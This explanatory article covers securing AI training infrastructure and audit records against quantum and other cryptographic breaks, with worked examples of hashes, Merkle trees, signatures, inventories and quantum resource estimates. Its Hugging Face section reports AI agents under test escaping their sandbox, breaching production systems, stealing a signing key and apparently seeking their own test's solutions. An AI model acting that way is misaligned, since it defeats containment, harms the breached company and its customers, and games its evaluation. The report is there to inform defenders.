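# Protecting AI training infrastructure and training audits against broken cryptography

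## What cryptography does in a training run

Training a large AI model occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months and produces a file of numbers. Regulators, customers and the developer's own staff may want to know which data, code and machines produced that file, but the file alone gives little reliable evidence of this. Most of the evidence they can get relies on cryptography, the mathematical methods for keeping data secret and detecting changes to it. A large quantum computer, which uses quantum states to solve a few kinds of problem far faster than an ordinary computer, would break some of these methods outright. Mathematicians may also find attacks that need no quantum computer, and engineers regularly use sound methods incorrectly. The harm from a failure depends on which method fails and what the training run uses it for.

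### The cluster and the example run

A training cluster consists mostly of GPUs, processors that do many arithmetic operations at once. They sit in servers called hosts, whose main processors (CPUs) load the data, start the training program and restart it after a crash. Each host also contains a management controller, a small separate computer that stays on when the rest of the machine is off. Operators use it to switch the server on, monitor its temperature and install firmware, the built-in software that runs before anything else. A network carries intermediate results between GPUs, and a storage system holds the training data and the checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model together with whatever else the program needs to resume from that moment.

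*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's training cluster in unusual detail. The largest model, with 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), was trained on up to 16,000 GPUs, eight to a server, with 240 petabytes of storage spread over 7,500 servers. The example used throughout is a run of about that size, with 16,000 GPUs in 2,000 hosts working for 100 days and saving a checkpoint every hour, or 2,400 in all. A survey, *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), puts one checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter model at 980 gigabytes, or 14 bytes per parameter. At that rate, each checkpoint of a model as large as Meta's takes up 5.7 terabytes, and all 2,400 take up about 13.6 petabytes.

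Training is also interrupted often. Over 54 days, Meta counted 466 interruptions. Of these, 47 were planned, for reasons such as firmware upgrades and changes to the data set, and 419 were unexpected, mostly because of faulty hardware. At the same rate, the example run would stop about 860 times, and the hosts would normally reload a checkpoint from storage after each stop. Each reload could introduce a wrong file, by accident or by design, and each firmware upgrade could introduce wrong code.

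### Integrity and secrecy

Data have integrity if they are exactly what their source produced, and a system protects integrity if anyone who checks would notice a change. Data are secret if outsiders cannot read them. Either property can fail without the other. If a thief copies the final model, secrecy is lost, but the developer's account of the training is still true. Someone who slips a few thousand altered documents into a public data set makes that account false without reading anything secret.

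Evidence about a training run depends first on integrity. Secrecy also matters because the model and the data are valuable. An auditor (a party other than the developer who checks claims about the run) may therefore have to work without seeing all of the model or data.

### Hashes and commitments

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common one, produces 32 bytes whether the file is a one-line setting or a 5.7-terabyte checkpoint. Changing a single bit of the file produces an unrelated fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same fingerprint. In the example run, a host hashes the hour-1,000 checkpoint when it writes the file and again when it reads it back. If the two fingerprints match, the file has not changed.

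An attacker who wants a collision, meaning any two files with the same hash, has an easier task than the 256-bit length suggests, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of files. A match becomes likely among roughly 2¹²⁸ files, so a 256-bit hash offers 128 bits of security against collisions, as Valsorda explains in *Quantum Computers Are Not a Threat to 128-bit Symmetric Keys*. Hashing that many files is still far beyond any computer.

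The comparison is only as reliable as the stored hash, and an intruder who can replace a checkpoint can often replace the hash stored beside it. A matching hash also doesn't show that the checkpoint was correct when it was saved, because a hash computed from wrong numbers will still match. Silent data corruption, in which a chip produces a wrong number without an error message, caused six of Meta's unexpected interruptions.

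A commitment removes the first of these weaknesses. The developer sends the auditor the hash of the hour-1,000 checkpoint in hour 1,000. The auditor cannot reconstruct the model from the 32-byte hash, and the developer cannot substitute another file when the auditor later asks for the checkpoint, because the substitute's hash would not match. If the data are short or guessable, the auditor could find them by hashing every candidate, such as all million possible values of a random seed between one and a million. To prevent this, the developer attaches a long random value to the data before hashing and reveals both at the end.

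### One hash for 2,400 checkpoints

The developer could send 2,400 separate hashes. A Merkle tree, a tree of hashes, fixes all of them with one. The developer first hashes every checkpoint, which gives 2,400 "leaves", and fills the row up to 4,096, the next power of two, with a fixed dummy value. It then takes neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair:

parent = SHA-256(left ‖ right)

where ‖ means that one value follows directly after the other. The 4,096 leaves give 2,048 parents, those give 1,024, and so on. Since 2¹² is 4,096, a single hash remains after twelve rounds. (Eleven would cover only 2,048 checkpoints.) This last hash is the root, and the developer sends it to the auditor.

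Suppose the auditor later asks for checkpoint 1,000. The developer hands over the file and twelve hashes, one from each level below the root. The auditor hashes the file, joins the result to the first of the twelve, hashes the pair, joins that result to the second, and continues to the top. If the final value equals the root, the file is the one the developer committed to. The twelve 32-byte hashes make a 384-byte proof. To pass off a different file, the developer would have to find a SHA-256 collision somewhere along the path. Well-designed programs also put one marker byte before a leaf and a different one before a pair, so that nobody can present a hash from the middle of the tree as a checkpoint.

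A hash tree saves only a modest amount of data for 2,400 checkpoints, because the full list of hashes takes just 76,800 bytes. It saves much more for training data. A tree over a billion documents has 30 levels, so proving that one document belongs to the data set takes 960 bytes of hashes, compared with 32 gigabytes for the full list.

### Encryption, key exchange, signatures and certificates

Symmetric encryption uses the same secret key to scramble data and to restore it. The usual method is AES, and AES-256 uses a 256-bit key. In the example run, the hosts encrypt each checkpoint before writing it to disk, so checkpoints on a stolen drive can't be read without the key. Two hosts that share a key can also protect the integrity of their messages by attaching to each one a hash that mixes in the key. But anyone who can check this hash can also create one, so it wouldn't convince a third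 party that a message was authentic if an auditor who held the key could have written it.

Key exchange lets two machines agree on a symmetric key over a line that others may be tapping. The example run needs it when the developer copies checkpoints to a second data centre. In the classic method, Diffie–Hellman, both sides know a prime number *p* and a number *g*. One side picks a secret *a* and sends the remainder of gᵃ after division by *p*; the other picks a secret *b* and does the same with gᵇ. Each side raises the number it received to the power of its own secret, and both get the remainder of gᵃᵇ, from which they derive the key. An eavesdropper who sees both messages must work out *a* or *b*. This is the discrete logarithm problem, which ordinary computers cannot solve at the sizes in use. Newer systems use the same method on an elliptic curve, which allows shorter keys.

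The holder of a private key can create a digital signature, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. A chip maker signs its firmware this way, and each host verifies the signature before installing an upgrade. With RSA, the oldest signature method still in wide use, the public key contains the product of two large primes. Anyone who can find those primes can compute the private key and forge the chip maker's signature without stealing the key.

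The host still has to know whose public key it is using. A certificate is a signed statement that a given key belongs to a given company, machine or chip. A GPU maker can issue one for a key inside each GPU, so that an auditor can tell a genuine GPU's signature from an impostor's. Certificates form chains, and the key at the top of a chain is one that the checker trusts from the start. Anyone who could forge that key's signatures could certify GPUs that do not exist.

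### What a quantum computer threatens

Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a quantum computer could solve the problems behind both RSA and Diffie–Hellman. For RSA, his method turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, take the powers of 7 and keep only the remainders after division by 15. These are 7, 4, 13 and 1, repeating every four steps. The remainder halfway through the pattern is 4, and its neighbours 3 and 5 are the factors of 15. For a 600-digit number, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find, but a quantum computer can find its length efficiently. A similar search yields discrete logarithms, including those on elliptic curves. Longer keys help little, because doubling the length multiplies the quantum computer's work only about eightfold. No existing machine can run the method at real key sizes, and forecasts differ on when one will.

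In *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2024) at NIST, the US standards agency, set out which standards quantum computers threaten. They describe the damage as falling on public-key methods, which use a private and a public key.

| Job in the example run | Usual methods | Quantum attack | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing firmware, certificates and records | RSA, elliptic-curve signatures | Shor's algorithm | Broken |
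| Agreeing on keys between sites | Diffie–Hellman, also on elliptic curves; RSA | Shor's algorithm | Broken |
| Encrypting stored checkpoints | AES-256 | Grover's algorithm | Holds |
| Hashes, commitments, Merkle trees | SHA-256 | Grover's algorithm, collision search | Holds |

Grover's algorithm is a general search method that lets a quantum computer find a key among *N* possibilities in about 0.79 × √*N* steps, where an ordinary computer may have to try all *N*. The steps have to run one after another, so Valsorda rejects the common conclusion that the algorithm halves the strength of every symmetric key. Splitting the search among 65,536 quantum computers cuts the work of each by a factor of only 256, so the total work goes up. He calculates that breaking AES-128, the weakest version of AES, would take about 140 trillion quantum circuits, each with 724 error-corrected qubits (the quantum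 counterpart of bits), running for ten years without a fault at a generous one microsecond per operation. He estimates that this is about 4 × 10²³ times as much work as breaking a 256-bit elliptic curve with Shor's algorithm. The ratio is rough, because it compares operations multiplied by qubits with operations alone, but even a thousandfold correction would not change the conclusion. AES-256 has 2¹²⁸ times as many possible keys as AES-128.

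SHA-256 commitments are secure only if nobody can find a collision, and Grover's algorithm is not the best way to find one. In theory, another quantum method takes about 2⁸⁵ steps instead of 2¹²⁸. Few cryptographers consider it a practical threat because it also needs a quantum-readable memory with about 2⁸⁵ entries, far more than all the storage in existence. A designer who wants a larger security margin can use SHA-384, which produces 48-byte hashes.

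NIST still holds this view. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*, in its final report of October 2026 NIST does not ask for symmetric methods to be replaced if they have at least 128 bits of security against classical computers. NIST counts hash functions among these methods. All of this applies to known attacks, not to a new flaw in AES or SHA-256 itself.

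### Later decryption and later forgery

Shor's algorithm breaks two of these jobs, and the harm from each arrives at a different time. In the case of secrecy, an attacker could tap the line between the two data centres today and store the key exchange and the encrypted checkpoints. Years later, a quantum computer could recover the secret *a* from the recorded exchange, and with it the AES key, so the strength of AES-256 would no longer matter. The attacker would not need to store all 13.6 petabytes, because the last checkpoint, at 5.7 terabytes, contains the finished model. This threat is known as "harvest now, decrypt later", and replacing the key exchange afterwards does not protect traffic that has already been recorded.

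An attacker cannot forge signatures until a computer can work out the private keys. Old signatures collected before then are of no use to the attacker, and a computer built later cannot install false firmware in a training run that has already ended. Moody and colleagues conclude that authentication systems may keep the old algorithms until such computers exist. This reasoning holds for a login, which is over in a second, but not for a training record, which people must be able to trust years after it is signed, when forgery may be possible.

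Suppose the developer signs the record of the example run in 2026 with an elliptic-curve key, and a dispute arises after the break. A forger can then compute the private key from the public one, write a second record with a different list of training data, date it 2026 and sign it. Both signatures verify. The date in each record is only text that the signer chose, and nothing else in the signature shows when it was made. A developer who regrets what it signed can also claim that the genuine record is a forgery. *What Is Trust Now, Forge Later (TNFL)?* treats this retroactive loss as the signature equivalent of harvesting. Ray Harishankar of IBM prefers the term "steal now, forge later", though the forger doesn't need to steal anything, because the public key is enough and isn't secret.

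Engineers have so far focused mainly on preventing the decryption of captured messages, according to the digital-rights group EFF, and are now turning to forged authentication. Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) reports the same order in US rules for sensitive federal systems, which require new key exchange by the end of 2030 and new signatures a year later. A developer mainly concerned with the evidence about a training run has less reason to delay new signatures, because the records it signs in the meantime will lose their value as evidence.

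Hashes partly solve this problem. If the auditor has kept the 32-byte root of the Merkle tree since 2026, a forged set of checkpoints will not match it, whatever signature is attached to them. The auditor can rely on his own copy, but to convince anyone else he has to show that he received it before the break.

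## Listing what depends on cryptography and what a forger would gain

The example run depends on many cryptographic checks besides the signature on the training record. Before that record exists, each host has verified signed firmware, loaded a signed driver, shown a certificate to the job scheduler (the program that assigns work to machines) and compared the hash of the training program with an expected value. A developer has to find all these checks to replace the weak ones, and has to know what a forger would gain from defeating each to decide which to replace first.

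### The layers of the cluster

Each layer relies on the ones beneath it. In secure boot, code fixed in the chip verifies the boot firmware when a host starts, the firmware verifies the next program, and so on up to the operating system. Firmware with a forged signature could alter the training program in memory and still report that every later check had passed. A forger at a higher layer can do less. For example, swapping a dataset changes what the model learns in one run but doesn't give the forger control of the machines.

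How long a check must resist forgery depends on its use. A certificate that lets a host join the run has to stop impostors for 100 days. If an auditor later uses the same certificate to show which machines took part, it has to resist forgery for as long as anyone may dispute the record, perhaps ten years.

| Layer | Usual cryptography | What a forger could do | How long the check must hold | Repair |
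|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boot firmware | RSA or elliptic-curve signatures, checked with a key fixed in the chip | Install malicious firmware that hides changes from later checks | Service life of the machine, often five years or more | Often new hardware |
| Management controllers | The same for firmware; TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, for remote login | Restart hosts and replace their firmware from outside the operating system | Service life | Firmware update if the chip accepts one, otherwise new hardware |
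| Drivers | Mostly RSA signatures | Run code that can read and change GPU memory | Until the next driver; ten years as evidence | Software |
| Machine identities | RSA or elliptic-curve keys inside GPUs and security chips | Pass off an unapproved or non-existent machine as an approved one | 100 days; ten years as evidence | Often new hardware |
| Job scheduling | Certificates, signed tokens, shared secret keys | Start, stop or redirect jobs | Minutes to months | Software |
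| Network traffic | Between sites, TLS with elliptic-curve or newer key exchange; between GPUs, often nothing | Read copied checkpoints; alter gradients | Integrity: the length of the connection. Secrecy: as long as the model is valuable | Mostly software |
| Code and container images (programs packed with their libraries) | SHA-1 or SHA-256 hashes, elliptic-curve signatures | Replace the training program | 100 days; ten years as evidence | Software |
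| Datasets | SHA-256 hashes, few signatures | Claim that the run used different data | Ten years | Software, but outside publishers must cooperate |
| Checkpoints and weights | SHA-256, AES, sometimes signatures | Pass off another model as the product of the run | Ten years | Software |
| Logs and audit records | SHA-256 hashes, RSA or elliptic-curve signatures | Rewrite the history of the run | Ten years | Software |

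GPUs constantly exchange gradients, the numbers the training program uses to calculate how far to adjust each parameter. Operators often leave this traffic unencrypted and unauthenticated for speed, so anyone who controls a network switch can alter it without forging anything. Better signatures elsewhere don't prevent this, so the operator has to control who can reach the network.

SHA-1, an older hash function, is an exception to the rule that hash functions remain secure. In 2017, researchers used ordinary computers to produce the first SHA-1 collision, a pair of different files with the same hash. Git, the program most developers use to track versions of their code, still identifies versions by SHA-1 in most projects. An insider could in principle prepare a harmless file and a harmful one with the same hash, have colleagues approve the harmless one, and later replace it with the harmful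 one. Git now rejects files that show signs of the known attack, but a record meant to last ten years should also contain a SHA-256 hash of the code.

According to Campbell (2026) in *AI Supply Chain Security*, publishers rarely sign datasets, so there is often no signature to forge. A hash published beside the data is no substitute, since an intruder may be able to replace both.

### Making the inventory

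A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a program. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies abroad published the current official guidance on its contents, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). A cryptographic bill of materials lists algorithms, keys, certificates and protocols. One entry for the example cluster might record an elliptic-curve key inside a particular GPU, certified by the GPU's maker, that can be replaced only by replacing the GPU.

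No official minimum exists yet for the cryptographic version. Executive Order 14412, the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (June 2026), requires one. CISA has 270 days, until 19 March 2027, to publish it, according to Digital Watch's *US sets post-quantum cryptography deadlines for federal systems*. The order also calls for procurement rules that would hold certain federal contractors to NIST's cryptographic standards, including the post-quantum ones, by the end of 2030. A cluster operator that sells to the government may therefore need the inventory even if it isn't concerned about forgery.

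CycloneDX is a common file format for such lists, but *Hidden Ciphers and Where to Find Them* (Näther and Hirsch, 2026) points out that its current version defines only how to record entries, not how to find them. The paper presents a scanner that searches files, without running them, for keys and other secret values, structured objects such as certificates, and places where code or settings use cryptography. On a test collection with known contents, the scanner reached an F1 score of 0.75. This score combines the share of real items that a scanner finds with the share of its reports that are correct. A score of 0.75 could mean that the scanner missed a quarter of the items and a quarter of its reports were wrong, or that all its reports were correct but it missed 40% of the items.

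Näther and Hirsch also ran the scanner on ten services in use. It went through 57,610 files in under six minutes and found 370 items, including 52 candidates for post-quantum replacement. Scanning is a quick way to start an inventory, but the number of items it missed is unknown because the hand-compiled list they compared it with was not exhaustive.

A training cluster is harder to scan than those ten services. The scanner covers source code, settings, lists of software dependencies and key files, but operators receive firmware and many drivers only as compiled programs. Other tools read compiled programs, but many of them search for the names of known functions. *Static Detection of Post-Quantum Cryptographic Algorithms in Stripped Binaries* (2026) explains that these signals disappear when a manufacturer strips out the names and builds the library code into the program. Commercial tools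 are also designed mainly to find vulnerable algorithms, so they may be unable to confirm that a supplier's update contains the promised replacement. The paper's own tool, Kestrel, looks for constants that post-quantum algorithms use in their arithmetic. Finding them shows that the code is present, but not that the machine runs it.

Even a complete list of algorithms wouldn't show which entries matter. *Architecture-Derived CBOMs for Cryptographic Migration* (2026) criticises current lists for largely omitting where cryptography fits in the system and why it was chosen. An elliptic-curve key that protects a staff login page can look the same in such a list as one that authenticates a GPU throughout its life. For the example cluster, each entry should also give the key's purpose, the date until which the check must hold, where the private key is stored, and every program that can use it.

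Only the suppliers have much of this information. Forrester's *New Executive Order Makes PQC Migration A Multiyear Operational Program* predicts that the new lists will reveal gaps in knowledge about vendors' products. The operator should ask each hardware supplier which algorithm verifies the first code that a device runs, and whether an update can change that algorithm. If a post-quantum version is coming, the operator should also ask whether it will work on machines already delivered. CISA has published a list of product categories that use post-quantum standards or are moving to them, including cloud services, web software and endpoint security. The list gives the operator some basis for judging a supplier's claim that nothing is available yet.

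Engineers can find what scanners and suppliers leave out by following one host from power-on to its first training step and writing down every point at which it accepts code, data or another machine's identity. Points with no check, such as the GPU network, belong on the list too.

### Campbell's model bill of materials

A cryptographic bill of materials describes the machinery. Campbell, an independent researcher, proposes a signed record for the model itself. It has seven parts, which cover:

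- the model's name, version and owner
- the data for its main training
- any earlier models it builds on
- the data, settings, scripts and random seeds for later adjustment ("fine-tuning")
- the hardware and software that did the training
- the packaging for release
- the signatures and certificates that protect the rest

The record goes through five stages. The developer first hashes every incoming file and sets aside those of unknown origin, then verifies any signatures the incoming files carry. Next, the developer signs the record twice, once with an elliptic-curve method and once with ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature standard based on structured lattices. A security chip then attests to the state of the signing machine. Finally, the system that will run the model checks all of this before loading the model. For archives, Campbell adds a signature with SLH-DSA, a post-quantum standard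 that relies only on hash functions.

The signatures would add very little storage or computing time. Campbell calculates that the two signatures and their certificates take up about 11.8 kilobytes for each checkpoint, whatever the size of the model. For all 2,400 checkpoints of the example run, that adds 28 megabytes to 13.6 petabytes of checkpoints. Verifying one ML-DSA signature takes about 54 microseconds.

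Hashing takes far longer. Campbell assumes that SHA-3, a newer alternative to SHA-256, processes about 500 megabytes a second in ordinary software and ten times as much with special circuits. At the lower speed, hashing one 5.7-terabyte checkpoint would take more than three hours, but the next checkpoint would be due an hour after the first. The developer can avoid this delay by having each of the 2,000 hosts hash its own share of the checkpoint and combining the results in a Merkle tree. Each share then takes about six seconds to hash.

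Campbell states that the proposal has had no empirical validation, and the journal published it as a "Hypothesis". The worked example, a small model of 110 million parameters, only illustrates the steps, and the overhead estimates come from published specifications and typical speeds. A trial implementation, an attempt to fill in the record for publicly available models, and a survey of experts are all still to come. The paper also includes a five-level scale for rating organisations, but its sample rating contains a slip. Campbell says a single score keeps the organisation off the top level, although three of the four scores fall below the paper's threshold.

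The paper's case for a new format is also weaker than it looks. The established formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, had both added fields for AI models and datasets by 2024, though Campbell writes that they do not capture details such as a model's data sources and settings. In May 2026, CISA and its G7 partners released a voluntary list of minimum contents for an AI bill of materials, which covers models, datasets, providers and licences (CSO Online, *CISA's AI SBOM guidance pushes software supply-chain oversight into new territory*, 2026). The proposal's main addition is to combine such a record with post-quantum signatures and attestation, but a developer could put those signatures on a record in an existing format.

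Some details of Campbell's proposal would also weaken a training audit. It lets older software check only the elliptic-curve signature, so anyone relying on that software gets no protection from the ML-DSA signature. Where the hardware can't yet make ML-DSA signatures, the proposal keeps the elliptic-curve key in hardware and the ML-DSA key in software. An intruder could then copy the ML-DSA key today and wait for a quantum computer to break the elliptic-curve key. The paper also suggests that checkpoints saved during training may need only a lighter record, without the part that holds the signatures. That may be reasonable for a company that cares only about the released model, but an audit of the example run would rely on those 2,400 checkpoints as its evidence.

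### Which layers to protect first

Boot firmware and management controllers carry the greatest risk. One forged manufacturer's signature could work on every host of the same model, so it could affect all 2,000 hosts at once. The machines stay in service for years, and the operator may have to replace them if their chips accept only RSA or elliptic-curve signatures.

The identity keys inside GPUs and security chips are about as hard to replace as firmware keys. Campbell notes that the security chips already installed in servers do not support ML-DSA and need new firmware or replacement. Identity keys rank slightly below firmware keys because a forger who fakes the existence of a GPU falsifies the evidence but does not gain control of a real machine.

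Logs and audit records come third. Forging them could falsify the account of the whole run, and they must remain trustworthy the longest, but the developer can change their signatures in software. Datasets and checkpoints come next, because the Merkle root in the audit record protects them as long as that record can be trusted. Malicious training code or drivers could do nearly as much harm as malicious firmware, but the operator can reinstall clean copies and update the signatures without buying anything. Job-scheduler credentials come last, since most expire within months and are easy to reissue.

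Traffic between the two data centres doesn't fit this order, because an attacker who breaks its encryption steals the model and leaves the record intact. That encryption is still among the first things to repair, because a stolen model can't be recalled and new key exchange usually needs only a software update.

The developer therefore shouldn't make these changes strictly in order of risk. It should change the key exchange between sites and the signatures on the audit record at once, because both changes are cheap and each month of delay adds traffic and records that will stay weakly protected. For firmware and chip keys, it should write post-quantum requirements into the next purchase contract, since machines bought now may still be running in five years. Forrester expects a similar order in federal agencies, some of which may be able to test new key exchange before they can sort out their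 signatures.

### The Hugging Face breach

Software flaws, stolen passwords and disloyal employees are easier ways to sabotage a training run today than a quantum computer, and new signature algorithms don't stop any of them. A critic could reasonably conclude that the money should go to ordinary security. The breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts public AI models and datasets, supports this view.

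From 9 to 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI had been testing how well the agents could find and exploit software flaws. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents escaped from the test environment through an unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that stores software packages. Hugging Face recovered traces of about 17,600 actions, most of which failed.

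Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's own summary of how the agents got in. The agents submitted datasets to the service that processes uploads. One dataset exploited a file format to make the service return local files, including passwords and access tokens, and another made it run the agents' code. From there, the agents moved into the internal network and the systems that hold the source code. Hugging Face believes they were looking for the solutions to their own test. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that appeared to be related to that test.

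According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the agents stole a key that signs identity tokens, the short-lived passes that programs use to identify themselves to each other, and issued valid tokens of their own. They didn't need to break any cryptographic algorithm, and a post-quantum one would have made no difference because they would have stolen its key in the same way. An inventory of which programs could read each private key might have helped, and a post-quantum migration needs the same inventory.

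The critic is right that theft is the main danger for now to logins and other short-lived checks, but a defender can recover from theft more easily than from a broken algorithm. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) records that the company had revoked and replaced the affected credentials by 16 July. The company also had detailed logs to study. Someone who computes a chip maker's private key from the public one never touches the chip maker's systems, so they leave no trace there. A new key of the same type would be just as easy to compute, and if the old key is fixed in the chips, the operator can't replace it.

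### What integrity checks add once an intruder is inside

Hugging Face also had to check whether the agents had changed anything. According to noze, they had obtained write access to source code, but the company found no unauthorised changes, and its published container images and packages matched their expected hashes. Without those hashes, it would have had to inspect or rebuild everything it had published.

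This is useful but limited evidence. It holds only if the agents couldn't alter the expected hashes, and it comes from the victim, with no independent confirmation in noze's account. The agents were looking for test solutions and apparently had no interest in sabotage, so the breach doesn't show whether the hashes would have exposed a careful saboteur.

Suppose such a saboteur takes over the example cluster in hour 1,500. If the developer has sent the auditor the hash of each checkpoint as it was saved, the intruder cannot replace any of the first 1,499 checkpoints without causing a mismatch. The later hashes are much weaker evidence, because the intruder can corrupt the training and let the cluster hash and sign the corrupted checkpoints as usual. Once investigators have dated the intrusion, the developer can restart from hour 1,499 and lose only the work done since. If the only hashes had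 been on the cluster's own storage, the developer would have no checkpoint it could trust.

What a forger gains also depends on where the signing key is stored. An intruder who copies the key from a host's memory can keep signing false records long after the developer has cleaned up the cluster. If the key is in a separate hardware module that never releases it, the intruder can get false records signed only while they still have access, and a log kept outside the cluster can show when the module signed them. An employee with full administrator rights faces the same limits if someone else controls the module and the log.

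## How soon a quantum computer could forge signatures

Keeping a private key inside a hardware module doesn't protect it from someone who can calculate it from the public key. How soon a quantum computer could do that depends on how large it has to be and how quickly the hardware improves. Estimates of the required size have fallen steeply since 2019.

### What the machine has to find

An elliptic curve is a set of points with a rule for adding two of them to get a third. The standard curve P-256, whose numbers are 256 bits long, has a public starting point *P*. A signer picks a secret number *m* and publishes the point *Q* = [*m*]*P*, which means *P* added to itself *m* times. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) describes the attacker's task as recovering *m* from *P* and *Q*. The best known method for ordinary computers takes about 2¹²⁸ steps.

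Shor's algorithm works with the function

f(a, b) = [a]P + [b]Q = [a + bm]P

Raising *a* by *m* and lowering *b* by one leaves f(a, b) unchanged. If *m* were 5, f(2, 3) and f(7, 2) would be the same point, because 2 + 3 × 5 and 7 + 2 × 5 both equal 17. The quantum computer evaluates the function on a superposition of all pairs (a, b). From its final measurement, an ordinary computer can work out the repeating step, and therefore *m*. Nearly all the computation consists of adding points. Once the attacker has *m*, they can sign any number of false firmware images on a laptop.

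### Physical and logical qubits

A physical qubit is a single device, such as a superconducting circuit or an atom held by a laser. The estimates for superconducting machines assume that one operation in a thousand goes wrong. Breaking a key takes many millions of operations, so a machine that didn't correct its errors would produce nonsense.

Engineers therefore spread each logical qubit, the reliable kind that the algorithm needs, over many physical ones. The machine repeatedly compares neighbouring physical qubits to reveal errors without revealing the stored value, and an ordinary computer called a decoder works out which errors occurred. If the physical error rate is below a certain threshold, adding more physical qubits makes the logical qubit more reliable. The best-understood scheme, the surface code, needs only a flat grid in which each qubit connects to its four neighbours.

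In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, Gidney (2025) shows how error correction determines the size of the quantum computer. One run of his algorithm lasts 12 hours, with a round of error checks every microsecond on up to 1,600 logical qubits, so there are about 7 × 10¹³ chances for a logical error. He therefore aims for an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ per logical qubit per round, at which 93% of runs finish without a logical error. To reach that rate, an active logical qubit requires 1,352 physical qubits, and an idle one, packed more densely, requires 430.

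The algorithm keeps 1,280 logical qubits idle and 131 active, and it needs workspace equal to another 126 active ones. The total is 897,864 physical qubits. On average the machine has to repeat the run about nine times, which takes five days. Gidney rounds these figures up to a million qubits and a week.

### The estimates for RSA

*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours using 20 million noisy qubits* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) made the same assumptions about the hardware, so the 2025 machine is about 22 times smaller purely because of better methods. The 2025 algorithm needs about 1,400 logical qubits, down from more than 6,000, because it computes an approximate answer piece by piece and never holds the full 2,048-bit number. Much of the remaining saving comes from denser storage and a more efficient way to prepare Toffoli gates.

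A Toffoli gate flips one qubit only if two others are both 1. Error-corrected machines have to prepare special quantum states for each of these gates, so the number of gates largely determines how long an attack takes. The 2025 algorithm uses 6.5 billion Toffoli gates, about twice as many as the earlier one, which is partly why it takes days instead of hours.

Gidney sees no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten without assuming better hardware. Most of the lower figures published in 2026 assume better hardware or concern elliptic-curve cryptography, which is easier for a quantum computer to break.

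### Elliptic curves fall first

Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, a team mostly from Google, published *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* in March 2026. It estimates that an attack on secp256k1, the 256-bit curve that Bitcoin uses, needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. Either version would fit on fewer than 500,000 physical qubits in a superconducting machine with the error rate and grid that Gidney assumes. Each Toffoli gate takes about 15 microseconds, so the attack would take 18 to 23 minutes. An older estimate for P-256 was 2,330 logical qubits and 126 billion Toffoli gates.

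The team kept its circuits secret to avoid helping attackers. Instead, it published a zero-knowledge proof that it has a circuit of the stated size and that this circuit added points correctly on 9,000 random inputs. The proof supports the counts of logical qubits and gates, but not the figure of 500,000 physical qubits, which comes from a separate calculation about hardware. *ECC Attack Circuit Drops to 835 Logical Qubits* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the French researcher André Schrottenloher has since published open circuits with nearly the same numbers of logical qubits and gates, which also supports the team's counts.

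The much-quoted figure of 1,098 logical qubits for breaking a 256-bit elliptic curve is also wrong. It comes from an earlier version of the abstract of *Reducing the Number of Qubits in Quantum Discrete Logarithms on Elliptic Curves* (Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher, 2026), a EUROCRYPT paper, and is the number for the smaller curve P-224. The corrected figure for a 256-bit curve is 1,193. The uncorrected abstract is still on the conference's page for the accompanying code, and later papers have copied the error. The method is slow, needing 22 runs of about 540 billion Toffoli gates each, so its low qubit count doesn't make it the most practical attack.

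Qubit counts kept falling through the year. In July, *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) described an algorithm that needs 835 logical qubits, but about 20 times as many Toffoli gates as Google's smaller circuit. *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that an 893-qubit circuit for adding points, found by October, stays within Google's limit on gates. Babbush and colleagues had warned that researchers have studied this problem much less than factoring, so the resources needed to solve it may fall further.

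### Smaller and slower machines

Other designs need far fewer physical qubits because they can connect qubits that are far apart, which allows more efficient error correction. The design in Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026), *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, uses lasers to move atoms during the computation. One of their codes encodes 1,480 logical qubits in 5,278 physical ones, fewer than four each, but the computation needs more atoms for processing and for preparing gates. They estimate that breaking P-256 would take ten days with 26,000 atoms. A machine with the 10,000 atoms in the title would be much slower. Running times vary about a hundredfold across their elliptic-curve designs, which suggests roughly three years for the smallest.

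*Computing 256-bit elliptic curve discrete logarithms in 26 days* (Häner, Tripier and colleagues, 2026) gives an estimate from IonQ, which builds quantum computers from electrically trapped atoms. The estimate is based on an architecture that IonQ proposed shortly before. The French company Alice & Bob works with "cat qubits", whose design suppresses one of the two main kinds of error. It estimates that breaking RSA-2048 would take 22,593 cat qubits running for three days, according to Ivezic (2026), in *Alice & Bob*.

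| Key | Type of machine | Physical qubits | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048 | Superconducting | 20 million | 8 hours | Gidney and Ekerå |
| RSA-2048 | Superconducting | Under 1 million | Under a week | Gidney |
| RSA-2048 | Neutral atoms | 102,000 | 97 days | Cain and colleagues |
| RSA-2048 | Cat qubits | 22,593 | 3 days | Ivezic |
| secp256k1 | Superconducting | Under 500,000 | 18–23 minutes | Babbush and colleagues |
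| P-256 | Neutral atoms | 26,000 | 10 days | Cain and colleagues |
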